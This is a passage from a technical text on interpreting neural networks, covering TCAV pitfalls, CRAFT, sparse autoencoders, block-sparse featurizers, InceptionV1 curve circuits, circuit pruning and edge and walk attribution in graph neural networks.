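The most common problem is correlated concepts. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a network on computer-drawn shapes in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV gave high scores to stripes, triangles and red. But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, whatever their colour, so it probably didn't use red. Red scored highly because its vector also encoded "triangle".

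A user can look for this by computing the cosine similarity between the vectors of related concepts. Mutually exclusive concepts also affect each other's vectors. In the same experiments, the vector for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so it also represented "not blue" and "not green".

A second weakness is that the classifier is trained to separate two sets of images, so its weights may not point in the direction of the concept. Suppose a concept raises both channels by 1 and the logit is channel 1 minus channel 2, so the concept doesn't change the logit. If the noise has a variance of 1 in channel 1 and 4 in channel 2, the best classifier weights the channels in the ratio 1 to ¼. The logit's derivative along (1, ¼) is then ¾ for every image, which gives a TCAV score of 1, the highest possible.

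Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same effect in a similar toy example. They recommend using the difference between the average activations of the two sets. In the example above, this difference is (1, 1), which correctly gives a derivative of zero. They tested this on a version of FunnyBirds in which a single part defines each class, so the networks had to use that part. The difference of averages gave the strongest possible result on all three networks, while the classifier weights did so on only one. The classifier is still better for detecting whether an image contains a concept.

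Averaging doesn't separate correlated concepts. If most of the red shapes in the examples are triangles, their average still represents triangles as well as redness. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) addresses this by taking the vectors for correlated concepts, such as "beard" and "necktie" in photos of men, and adjusting them after training until they are at right angles. A simpler precaution, when images of neckties without beards are available, is to include them among the negative examples for "beard".

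The score also depends on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues tested 16 concepts on six ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50. For 14% of the concept-class pairs, the direction of the effect in at least a quarter of the layers differed from its direction in the rest. The score can also depend on position, because the vector has a separate weight for each channel at each position. If all the example images have stripes on the left, the vector represents stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing scores at several layers and plotting the length of the vector at each position.

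### CRAFT: directions from factorised activations

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. CRAFT, from Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, extracts concepts from the activations themselves, one class at a time. It starts with all the images that the network assigns to the class, including its mistakes, and cuts them into crops. Each crop goes through the network and gives one vector, the average activation of each channel. With the vectors of all crops stacked in a matrix $A$, CRAFT looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries that minimise

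$$\|A - UW^\top\|^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, stored as a direction across the channels, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Since no entry of $U$ or $W$ can be negative, every crop is a sum of concepts, such as 3 of one and 1 of another, and concepts can't cancel out. People then name each concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. For "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

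The factorisation uses far fewer concepts than there are channels, so it can't recover every feature a layer stores in superposition. Factorising one class at a time reduces this problem, because a single class involves fewer features.

Late layers tend to merge everything that belongs to a class, which can make a concept hard to name. In that case, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, splitting the concept into parts.

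A concept that makes sense to people may not matter to the network. To measure each concept's importance, CRAFT varies the amounts of all concepts at random and computes how much of the variation in the output is due to each one, including its interactions with the others (the total Sobol index). *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that on more than 100,000 images these indices identified important concepts better than earlier measures, as judged by deletion and insertion tests. When people had to predict a network's outputs, CRAFT's explanations helped them more than attribution maps did in two of three scenarios.

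### Linking a concept to pixels

CRAFT can also show where a concept appears in an image. It differentiates the amount of the concept with respect to the network's activations, so any gradient-based attribution method can trace the concept back to the pixels. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photo of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel", and an ordinary heat map did not explain the error. CRAFT's two most important concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in photos of people shovelling snow or soil. A person chose these names by looking at the image crops, and the network may be responding to something slightly different.

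Concept relevance propagation does something similar with LRP, which divides the logit among the network's units layer by layer. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes how to stop at a chosen layer, set the relevance of every channel but one to zero, and continue down to the pixels. The resulting map shows only the evidence that passed through that channel. If the LRP rules stay the same, the maps for all channels of the layer add up to the ordinary LRP map.

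In an example with a dog, the channel for fur received more relevance than the channel for eyes, a difference the combined map could not show. To find out what a channel represents, the method collects the images in which that channel received the most relevance, rather than those in which it was most active. This basic version still treats each channel as one concept, so its results can be misleading when there is superposition.

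### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for all of a layer's features at once, and may find more of them than there are channels. Researchers first used SAEs widely on language models. The SAE turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $z$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from the list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

Training minimises

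$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. The second term keeps most features at zero. In the two-channel example, an SAE could rebuild the activations (1, 1) from fur and a wheel, with feature activations of 1 and 1 and a penalty of 2λ. It could also use lettering alone. If every direction has length 1, the lettering direction is (0.71, 0.71) and needs an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. The SAE therefore uses lettering, which is correct as long as fur and wheels rarely appear together.

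Each position in a CNN layer's grid gives one activation vector. A final layer with a 7×7 grid and 768 channels therefore gives 49 vectors of length 768 per image, and one SAE processes them all, much as one filter processes every position. Most positions show background and activate the layer weakly, so researchers often favour strongly activated positions when training the SAE, to save computation. The SAE then gets few examples of features that occur mainly in backgrounds.

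#### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

The ten curve-detecting channels in layer 3b of InceptionV1 leave gaps between the orientations they cover. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the network's early layers, sampling ten positions per image with probability proportional to their activation. Gorton then measured the features' responses to computer-drawn curves, as the original researchers had done for the channels. Some features closely matched the known channels, and others responded to orientations in the gaps.

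The SAE also split up channels that respond to more than one thing. Channel 359 responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the SAE represented it mainly with three features: one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty λ, the feature for both orientations weakened and the other two grew stronger, so the combined feature was probably an artefact of the SAE. Researchers can check other odd features the same way. Gorton presents these results as examples from early work and did not measure how often SAE features are easier to interpret than channels.

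#### Which branch a feature uses

InceptionV1 passes its input through parallel branches with filters of different sizes and joins their outputs. Gorton had trained the SAEs for layers 3a and 3b on one branch each, expecting every feature to stay within one branch. A later SAE trained on all of 3b showed that many features extend across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80% of their weight in the 5×5 branch.

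*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this to layers 4a to 4e. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps the *k* largest feature activations, here 32, and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty term. Bozoukov also used the same weights for encoding and decoding to reduce the number of features that never activate. The 5×5 branch seemed to specialise in geometric shapes in 4a, in animals in particular poses or positions in 4b, and in particular species by 4d and 4e. Colour features relied largely on a 1×1 branch.

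The evidence consists of selected examples, and the concentration is moderate. Most animal-part features in 4d had 40% to 60% of their weight in the 5×5 branch. That branch has only about an eighth of the layer's channels, but if these percentages measure vector length, even a random direction would have about 35% of its length there (√⅛ ≈ 0.35).

#### Checking that a feature matters

Images from all activation levels, feature visualisations and drawn stimuli help establish what an SAE feature responds to, but not whether the network uses it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) tested whether features are used in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern CNN, trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft. Sharma picked eight features that seemed to represent parts such as landing gear or cabin windows, and took the 50 image patches that most activated each one.

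| Intervention | Average drop in the correct logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.50 | 22% |
| Blur a random area of the same size | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero at all positions | 0.10 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero at all positions | 0.00 | 0% |

Blurring removes everything in the area, so the large drop shows that the region matters but doesn't show that the feature matters. Removing the feature itself had almost no effect. Sharma suggests that the evidence for each aircraft is spread over several features and positions. The feature names are also uncertain. All 50 top patches for the "landing gear" feature came from Boeing 737s, so the feature may represent that aircraft as much as its landing gear.

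### One family of curves instead of many detectors

TCAV, CRAFT and SAEs all assume that a feature is a single direction, but a curve's orientation may not fit that assumption. Suppose a layer stores the orientation θ in two channels as (cos θ, sin θ), so that the possible orientations form a circle. An SAE that can use only one feature at a time has to place many directions around the circle, each active over a narrow range of orientations. These would look like separate curve detectors, although the layer stores one continuous quantity.

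In June 2026, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argued that this is what happened in InceptionV1. Their alternative to the SAE, the block-sparse featurizer, groups directions into blocks:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in \text{top } k} z_g D_g$$

$D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ contains one number for each direction. The featurizer keeps the $k$ blocks whose $z_g$ is longest and sets the others to zero. Every number in a kept block can take any value, including a negative one. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its direction indicates which variant of it is present. In the circle example, a single block has two directions. Its $z_g$ has length 1 for every curve, and the two numbers give the curve's orientation.

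#### Evidence

Fel and colleagues first built artificial activations by adding up points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. Individual blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, while the SAE recovered about 53%. The test favours blocks because the data had the structure that the method assumes.

In the InceptionV1 experiment, each block had 16 dimensions, and the network was shown drawn curves at every orientation. One block stayed active throughout the full rotation, and its output traced a single closed loop. Waves that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation in this loop. The wave that repeats every 180° may explain why some channels respond to two opposite orientations.

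With sixteen dimensions, noise could in principle produce such waves. As a control, Fel and colleagues passed a signal with only the once-per-turn wave, plus matching noise, through the same block. The other two waves then accounted for 0.04% each, so in the real data they come from the network.

However, the control doesn't show whether the network has one feature or many. Separate detectors with narrow, evenly spaced tuning curves would produce the same kinds of waves, because narrow peaks contain high frequencies. Channels, SAE features and the block can all describe the same activations, and the main reason to prefer the block is that its description is simpler.

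In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun measured simplicity on DINOv3, a vision transformer, by counting the bits needed to describe its activations to a given accuracy. Grouping directions into blocks saves bits because there are fewer items to choose from. Naming 8 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 64 bits, whereas naming 32 active directions out of 4,000 takes about 265. The total also includes the bits for the values and the remaining error, and it was lowest for blocks of two to four dimensions. Even when a block had 16 dimensions available, it rarely used more than about four.

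#### Limits

Nobody has yet shown that InceptionV1's later layers use the curve family as a whole. Fel and colleagues describe all their analysis before the final experiments as "purely statistical", and those experiments changed blocks in an image generator, not in InceptionV1. Every block has the same preset size, although features may need different numbers of dimensions. The researchers expect language and video to require other structures.

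#### Consequences for SAE users

If orientation is one continuous feature, Gorton's new curve detectors do respond to curves, but they are not separate features. A larger SAE could then divide the same range of orientations among even more detectors, so the number of features an SAE finds would depend partly on its settings.

Existing SAEs are still useful because their features can be grouped after training. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* clusters a language model's SAE features by which ones tend to activate together, and recovers several continuous families. For a CNN, a user can create images that vary in one property and check whether one feature's response fades as the next one's rises. Such features should be suppressed together when testing whether the network uses them, because neighbouring features may compensate for the loss of one.

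## Working out how a CNN's layers build a feature

Once researchers know what two channels in neighbouring layers respond to, they can interpret the weights between them as a step in a computation. A circuit is a small set of units and connections in a network that carries out one identifiable computation, such as detecting a curve from short lines. A team at OpenAI did much of the early work on circuits in CNNs, studying InceptionV1 and publishing its results in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021.

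### Reading the weights between two channels

In a convolutional layer, each pair of input and output channels has a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Activity in the input channel raises the output where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative.

Suppose a channel detects small arches (∩) with the help of three line detectors in the layer before. Its 3×3 grids are zero except at three positions:

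| Input channel | Middle left | Top centre | Middle right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line (/) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Flat line (—) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling line (\\) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

An arch has a rising line on the left, a flat line at the top and a falling line on the right, so the sum is 3. A bowl (∪) has the falling line on the left and the rising line on the right, so its sum is −2, which ReLU turns into 0. A flat line at the top gives 1 by itself, and a bias of −2 would remove that response while leaving the arch at 1. Anyone who knows what the three input channels respond to can work this out from the weights, without running the network on any images.

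For a real channel the procedure is:

1. Sort the input channels by the size of their weights and keep the largest.
2. Find out what each of them responds to. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, label each channel with its feature visualisation, much as a programmer who is decoding a compiled program gives names to its variables.
3. Read each grid by position.
4. Do the same for the input channels, and continue back towards the pixels.

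*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows such a grid for the curve detectors in layer 3b of InceptionV1. This 5×5 grid connects an early curve detector in layer 3a to a 3b detector for the same orientation. The large positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The 3b detector therefore responds most when the early detector is active all along the arc. In the grid from the early detector for the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

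These negative weights probably cancel weak, unwanted responses from 3a. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 3a channels also respond weakly to curves turned by 180°, but the 3b channels do not. Suppose a 3b arch detector has a weight of 1 from the 3a arch detector and −0.5 from the 3a bowl detector. If a bowl activates the 3a arch detector at 0.2 and the 3a bowl detector at 1, the sum is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the 3b channel stays at zero.

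Convolution makes it practical to read the weights this way. A fully connected network trained on images learns the same edge detector many times, with separate weights for each position. A CNN has one channel for each feature instead of tens of thousands of shifted copies, so there are far fewer weights to read. The grid also preserves the image's spatial layout, so the weights that detect an arc form a visible arc.

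### When layers lie between the two channels

Many of InceptionV1's 5×5 convolutions follow a 1×1 convolution that squeezes the input into a few channels to save computation. These squeezed channels tend to respond to several unrelated things, so it helps to skip them and multiply the two sets of weights together. The expanded weight from input channel $i$ to output channel $o$ at position $p$ is

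$$W_p(i \to o) = \sum_k W_p(k \to o)\,W(i \to k)$$

where $k$ runs over the squeezed channels. The 5×5 grids described above are of this kind. For longer stretches, Voss and colleagues replace every nonlinear step with the closest linear one and let backpropagation compute the product.

Expanded weights can show patterns that are not visible in the weights between adjacent layers. Channel 208 in layer 3b, for example, gets its strongest weights from five channels that contrast black and white with colour. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that these five channels together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

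But leaving out ReLU can also give a completely wrong answer. Let $h_L$ and $h_R$ be the amounts of fine texture to the left and right of a position, and suppose a boundary detector computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_L - h_R) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_R - h_L)$$

With 3 on one side and 1 on the other, the output is 2 whichever side has more. Without the ReLUs the two terms cancel, so the expanded weights are zero even though the output depends only on texture. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a real boundary detector, channel 345 in layer 3b. Computing the gradient for particular images is one way to detect it. At $h_L = 3$ and $h_R = 1$, the gradient is 1 for the left side and −1 for the right.

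### The claims of *Zoom In*

*Zoom In* made three claims, which it called speculative. The first is that features are directions in a layer's activations and that people can understand them. The second is that the weights connecting features form circuits, which people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different models.

The main evidence for features was the curve detectors. Feature visualisation, photos, drawings and rotated images all supported the same description of them. The circuits also supported it, because the weights implement a plausible way of detecting curves, the later channels that use the curve detectors respond to things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals, and a version with hand-written weights behaves similarly.

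As an example of a circuit, the essay describes how InceptionV1 detects dog heads. Over several layers, the network has one set of channels for heads facing left and a mirrored set for heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. A later channel adds the two and responds to heads facing either way. One can test this description by editing the network. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

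Another circuit provides evidence for superposition. A channel in layer 4c detects cars, with positive weights for windows at the top of its grid and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several channels that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before combining them, so the mixing is not just a failure to tell them apart.

The evidence for recurrence across models was much thinner, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in four CNN architectures, and in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects, but had not shown that the same weights connect those features in each model. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a curve feature in a vision transformer and found that line detectors combine into a curve detector,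 which then combines with other lines into a more complex one. This is a single circuit, but it matches InceptionV1's even though the transformer has no convolutional layers like InceptionV1's.

### How InceptionV1 detects curves

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, followed the curve detectors all the way back to the pixels. The circuit has about 50,000 weights in five layers, and its main steps are:

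- The earliest layers contain Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle.
- Gabor filters combine into rough line detectors.
- These combine into cleaner line detectors and early curve detectors.
- Lines and early curves combine into the curve detectors of layer 3b.

At each step, the positive weights follow the outline of the new shape, and the input at each point is a line or curve that runs in the same direction as the outline there.

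#### Rotated copies

Fifty thousand weights would be far too many to read one by one, but most of them repeat a few patterns. The ten curve detectors are approximately rotated copies of each other, and so are many of the line detectors that feed them. If $T$ is a rotation that turns channel $a$ into channel $T(a)$, the weights satisfy, approximately,

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

provided that the grid itself is rotated as well. Ten early and ten late curve detectors at evenly spaced orientations have 100 grids between them but only ten different relative angles, so ten grids determine the other 90. Over the whole circuit, symmetry reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

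Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found many other families of this kind in InceptionV1. Early layers contain copies of the same feature in different colours and orientations, and the middle layers contain many mirrored pairs, such as dog snouts facing left and right. To test whether the families were real, they trained a new network in which half the channels had 16 rotated copies by design. Its accuracy was very poor, but it learned curve, boundary and fur detectors similar to InceptionV1's.

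A theorem in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) helps explain why training produces such patterns. For example, suppose a network gives any photo and its mirror image the same output. Mirroring all its filters then produces a second network that computes the same function. If that function determines the weights up to the order of the channels, the mirrored filters must be the original ones in a different order, so each layer already contains the mirror image of every filter in it. The theorem depends on this assumption about the weights, which mathematicians have proved for many kinds of network but not all.

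Real families don't fit the equation exactly. Some lack a member, and a copy may have a few connections that the others don't. Someone who reads one channel and assumes the rest are identical would miss these exceptions.

#### Writing the weights by hand

To check that they had understood the circuit, the researchers rebuilt it. One of them wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of channels across five layers, using only the description of the algorithm. The hand-written detectors approximately matched the originals on drawn curves over the whole range of radii and orientations.

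A network built from this description detects curves, which is strong evidence that the description is complete enough to work. If the description had left out an essential step, the network would have failed. Building the network also guards against a common problem in explaining neural networks, where explanations sound convincing but are too vague to be proven wrong.

A match on drawn curves doesn't prove that InceptionV1 uses only this algorithm, since different weights can give similar outputs. The hand-written version was also less robust to colour and texture than the original, so the original weights do something that the short description leaves out. It's also unclear why InceptionV1's curve detectors respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the spokes of a wheel. *Curve Detectors* lists several possible reasons, including that this is just a side effect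 of how the network builds the detectors, but doesn't favour any of them.

### Objections to reading circuits by hand

The published circuits are hand-picked. Olah and colleagues chose some of their examples because the weights were clean, and Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 channels well. One reply is that the method also works on features nobody was looking for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of channels that researchers would not have expected in advance, though they might have expected curve detectors. These channels respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often occurs at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

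Choosing connections by hand is a more serious problem. Someone who explains a car detector by its three largest grids ignores hundreds of smaller ones. Nobody knows how much the smaller grids matter together, and Voss and colleagues admit that they don't.

The work is also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months, although they say the basic function of most families is clear at a glance.

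Channels with several meanings are the hardest case. If two connected channels each respond to five unrelated things, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and the weight alone doesn't show which of these the network uses. Researchers can address this by replacing channels with the features of a sparse autoencoder, or by finding the part of the network responsible for each meaning.

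### Pruning a CNN down to one feature

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, automated the choice of connections. Their method removes as many grids of weights as possible while keeping one channel's activations nearly the same. It scores each grid by the size of its contribution to the channel $f$,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \left|a_p\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_p}\right|$$

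where $a_p$ is the grid's output at position $p$ and $Z$ is the number of positions. This is gradient times input without the sign, applied inside the network. The method adds up the scores over a set of images, keeps the highest-scoring grids and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't retrain the network, so whatever remains was already there.

They measured success by correlating the channel's original activations with those of the pruned network on 2,000 ImageNet photos. One channel in the third layer of AlexNet had 12,864 grids leading to it, and 13 were enough for a high correlation. The whole circuit then fits in one diagram, which suggests that the channel mostly detects a magenta dot to the right of centre. The ordinary feature visualisation looked much more complicated.

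Some channels can be pruned further than others. Hamblin and colleagues pruned the grids for each of the 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to have sparse weights. With half its grids left, every channel's responses had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals. With a fifth or fewer left, some channels' responses stayed almost unchanged while others deteriorated quickly.

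A high correlation can also hide a rare second function. If something unusual in one of the 2,000 photos raises a channel's activation to five standard deviations above average, that photo accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the channel's activations, so a circuit that misses it can still reach a correlation of 0.99. A user should therefore also compare the two sets of activations on the top images.

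#### Separating the meanings of one channel

Pruning with selected images can separate a channel's functions. One channel in AlexNet's fifth layer responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network once to preserve the response to terriers and once to preserve the response to metal. Each resulting circuit still responded to the images it was pruned for at levels of pruning where it had lost the other response. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer grids and diverged in later layers.

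If the channel detected some hidden property common to terriers and cylinders, the two circuits would have been the same. As a control, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the images, split them at random and pruned for each half. The resulting circuits were largely the same.

They also analyzed a circle detector. A circuit pruned to preserve the detector's response to one arc still responded to larger and smaller arcs at the same angle, but not to arcs at other angles. Circuits for two different angles shared less than a tenth of their grids. Right-angled corners inhibited the detector, which helps explain why it detects circles but not squares.

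### Automatic circuit discovery since 2024

Later methods look for circuits that span whole tasks or concepts. *EXP-CAM* (2025) reports that in 2024 Rajaram and colleagues extracted the parts of vision models responsible for recognising particular concepts, and showed that editing them could change predictions and make a model more robust. Rajaram acknowledges that the method needs a well-defined set of images for the concept, and that it always returns a fixed number of channels per layer, regardless of how many the real circuit has.

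Recent work has moved towards vision transformers. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) selects individual connections instead of a fixed number of units. It pairs each photo with an altered copy without the object, and uses activation patching, which replaces a signal inside the network with its value from the other image. It can then remove connections that matter little to the model's decision. Signals from a realistic altered photo are less likely to produce abnormal activations than the zeros that Hamblin and colleagues used. The method then tests the circuit by using it to steer the model's output.

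Automatic discovery removes much of the labour of choosing connections, but someone still has to work out what each part of the circuit computes. A circuit found with one set of images may also not be the one the network uses on others. *Certified Circuits* (2026) is about guaranteeing that a discovered circuit is stable.

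## Tracing a GNN's prediction back to nodes, edges and walks

An image is a simple graph in which each pixel is a node linked to the pixels next to it. Attribution methods for CNNs can therefore score a graph's nodes with few changes, but scoring its edges takes an extra step.

### Scoring nodes

Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, tried three image methods on graphs: the gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP. In their toy task, nodes are people who are sick or healthy, and edges are contacts that are physical or virtual. A sick person infects everyone they have physical contact with, unless that person is immune. The GNN predicts each person's state one step later. For one healthy person who caught the disease, the three methods disagreed:

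- The gradient gave the highest score to that person's own node, since being sicker at the start would have meant being more infected at the end.
- Guided backpropagation highlighted the sick neighbour but gave the edge between them very little weight.
- LRP gave positive relevance to the neighbour's sickness and to the contact being physical, and negative relevance to the person's own initial health.

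The LRP result is closest to how a person would describe the cause, but it left out another node. This network combined messages by taking their maximum, so LRP assigned relevance only to the largest message. If two sick neighbours could each explain an infection, LRP may therefore show only one.

Baldassarre and Azizpour also trained a GNN to predict how well organic compounds dissolve in water. LRP assigned positive relevance to the hydroxyl (OH) groups on the outside of a molecule and negative relevance to non-polar aromatic rings. This agrees with textbook chemistry, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful.

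Also in 2019, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, rebuilt CAM and Grad-CAM with nodes in place of image positions. If $h_{n,k}$ is channel $k$ of node $n$ after the last message-passing layer and $N$ is the number of nodes, the Grad-CAM score of node $n$ is

$$M_n = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k h_{n,k}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\frac{\partial S}{\partial h_{m,k}}$$

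As with images, this matches CAM when the network ends in a mean readout and one linear layer. Pope and colleagues tested the methods on scene graphs, which link the objects in a photo, and on three sets of molecules. The molecular tasks were to predict whether a compound crosses the blood-brain barrier, inhibits a particular enzyme or activates the estrogen receptor. They found that Grad-CAM was the most suitable method for moderately sized graphs.

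A Grad-CAM score belongs to a node's final state, which already contains information from its neighbours. In the path a–b–c from the first section, with a sum readout of 34, the two kinds of node score differ:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input value | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM at the last layer | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gradient × input | 5 | 14 | 15 |

Both rows of scores add up to 34. Grad-CAM splits the output among the atoms where the information ended up, whereas gradient times input splits it among the atoms where the information started. An atom may therefore score highly in a Grad-CAM map because of the atoms around it.

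Yuan and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM is also unsuited to networks that label single nodes. *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki, 2021) scored each edge by summing the scores of the messages that cross it, then checked how many of the correct edges ranked highest. When the network labelled nodes in small house-shaped patterns attached to a random graph, Grad-CAM found 20% of the correct edges, the gradient 91% and random scores 15%. When it detected benzene rings in whole molecules, Grad-CAM found 88% and the gradient 62%.

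This may be because Grad-CAM's formula averages the gradient over the whole graph and applies the same weights to every node, even though the network labels a node using only nodes within a few steps of it. A node too far away to affect the output can then score as highly as a direct neighbour.

### Giving each edge a gate

The input to a GNN lists which edges exist, so the edges themselves have no numerical values to differentiate with respect to. If edges have features, such as bond types, gradients can be computed for those features. Baldassarre and Azizpour note that edges without features receive neither gradients nor relevance, even though the network depends on them.

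The remedy is to multiply the message on each edge $e$ by a gate $g_e$. A gate of 1 leaves the message unchanged, and a gate of 0 blocks it. The edge gradient is the derivative $\partial S/\partial g_e$ with all gates at 1. For the path a–b–c, the final value of node a becomes

$$1 + 4g_{ab} + g_{ab}^2 + 3\,g_{ab}\,g_{bc}$$

which is 9 when both gates are 1. Edge integrated gradients raises all the gates together from 0 to 1 and averages the gradient along the way:

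$$A_e = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial g_e}\bigg|_{\text{all gates}\,=\,t} dt, \qquad \sum_e A_e = S(\text{all gates } 1) - S(\text{all gates } 0)$$

The second equation is completeness, with the graph without edges as the baseline. In the example, the baseline output is 1, which is a's own value, so the edges share the remaining 8:

| Edge | Edge gradient | Drop when removed | Edge integrated gradients |
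|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 9 | 8 | 6.5 |
| b–c | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 12 | 11 | 8 |

The removal scores add up to more than 8 because c's value of 3 reaches a only if both edges are present, so each edge gets full credit for it. Integrated gradients gives each edge half of the 3.

The gradient for a–b exceeds even the removal score, because part of a's value travels to b and back, crossing the edge twice. Using a separate gate for each layer removes this discrepancy. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) proved in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* that in a linear GNN, the gradient of an edge's gate in one layer equals the drop in output when the edge is removed from that layer alone. Here a–b scores 3 in the first layer and 6 in the second. With ReLU the equality does not hold exactly, but the two sets of scores stayed very similar in their tests.

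Most software stores an undirected edge as two directed ones, each with its own gate. In the example, b→a scores 6 and a→b scores 0.5. Adding the two scores gives 6.5 for the undirected edge and preserves completeness.

Gates can also be used to score edges without gradients. Kasanishi and colleagues adapted LIME by weakening random sets of edges, running the network each time, and fitting a linear model that predicts the output from the gates. The linear model's coefficients are the edge scores. The method found 99% of the benzene-ring edges. On three graphs of citations, co-authors and products, it did about as well as removing edges one at a time, in a tenth to a third of the time.

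### Where to place the gate

In some architectures, it matters whether the gate acts before or after the layer computes its weights. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish two positions:

- **Before normalisation or attention.** Closing the gate lowers the degree that a GCN computes, or takes the edge out of GAT's softmax, so the weights on the remaining edges change. This imitates deleting the edge from the data.
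- **On the finished message.** Closing the gate blocks one message and leaves all other weights as they were.

Suppose one GCN layer without a learned matrix runs on the path a–b–c, and its output at node a is 1.32. A gate on the message along b–c has a gradient of 0 for that output, because the edge doesn't touch a. A gate applied to the same edge before normalisation has a gradient of −0.14, because it changes b's degree, which normalisation uses to scale b's message to a.

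The baseline also changes with the gate position. With all messages blocked, node a keeps half its own value, 0.5. With all edges deleted, it keeps its full value of 1. Edge integrated gradients therefore divides up 0.82 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. A completeness check has to use the baseline for the chosen gate position.

For GIN, it makes no difference whether we block messages or delete their edges. Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two interventions are equivalent whenever every layer sums its messages with weights that don't depend on which edges exist. Taking the mean breaks this condition. For example, if a node receives messages of 4 and 2, blocking the second sets it to zero and gives a mean of 2, but deleting its edge gives a mean of 4.

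A gate before normalisation suits questions about the data, such as what the network would predict if one paper had not cited another. The gate should be applied to the message itself if the aim is to find out which messages the network relied on for the graph as it is.

### Scoring walks with GNN-LRP

Edge scores still don't show that c's value reached a through b. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle et al., 2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which scores whole walks. A walk consists of one node at the input and one after each layer, and it can stay at the same node from one layer to the next.

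In the example, the 9 at node a is the sum of a's value after the first layer, 3, and b's, 6. The 3 came from a (1) and b (2), and the 6 came from a (1), b (2) and c (3). This gives five walks:

| Walk | Score |
|---|---|
| a → a → a | 1 |
| b → a → a | 2 |
| a → b → a | 1 |
| b → b → a | 2 |
| c → b → a | 3 |

A real network has many channels per node, with learned weights between them. GNN-LRP applies the LRP rule to one step of the walk at a time. In a GCN, channel $j$ of node $u$ receives from the next node on the walk, $v$,

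$$R_{u,j} = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_{uv}\,h_{u,j}\,w_{jk}}{\sum_{u'}\sum_{j'}\lambda_{u'v}\,h_{u',j'}\,w_{j'k}}\;R_{v,k}$$

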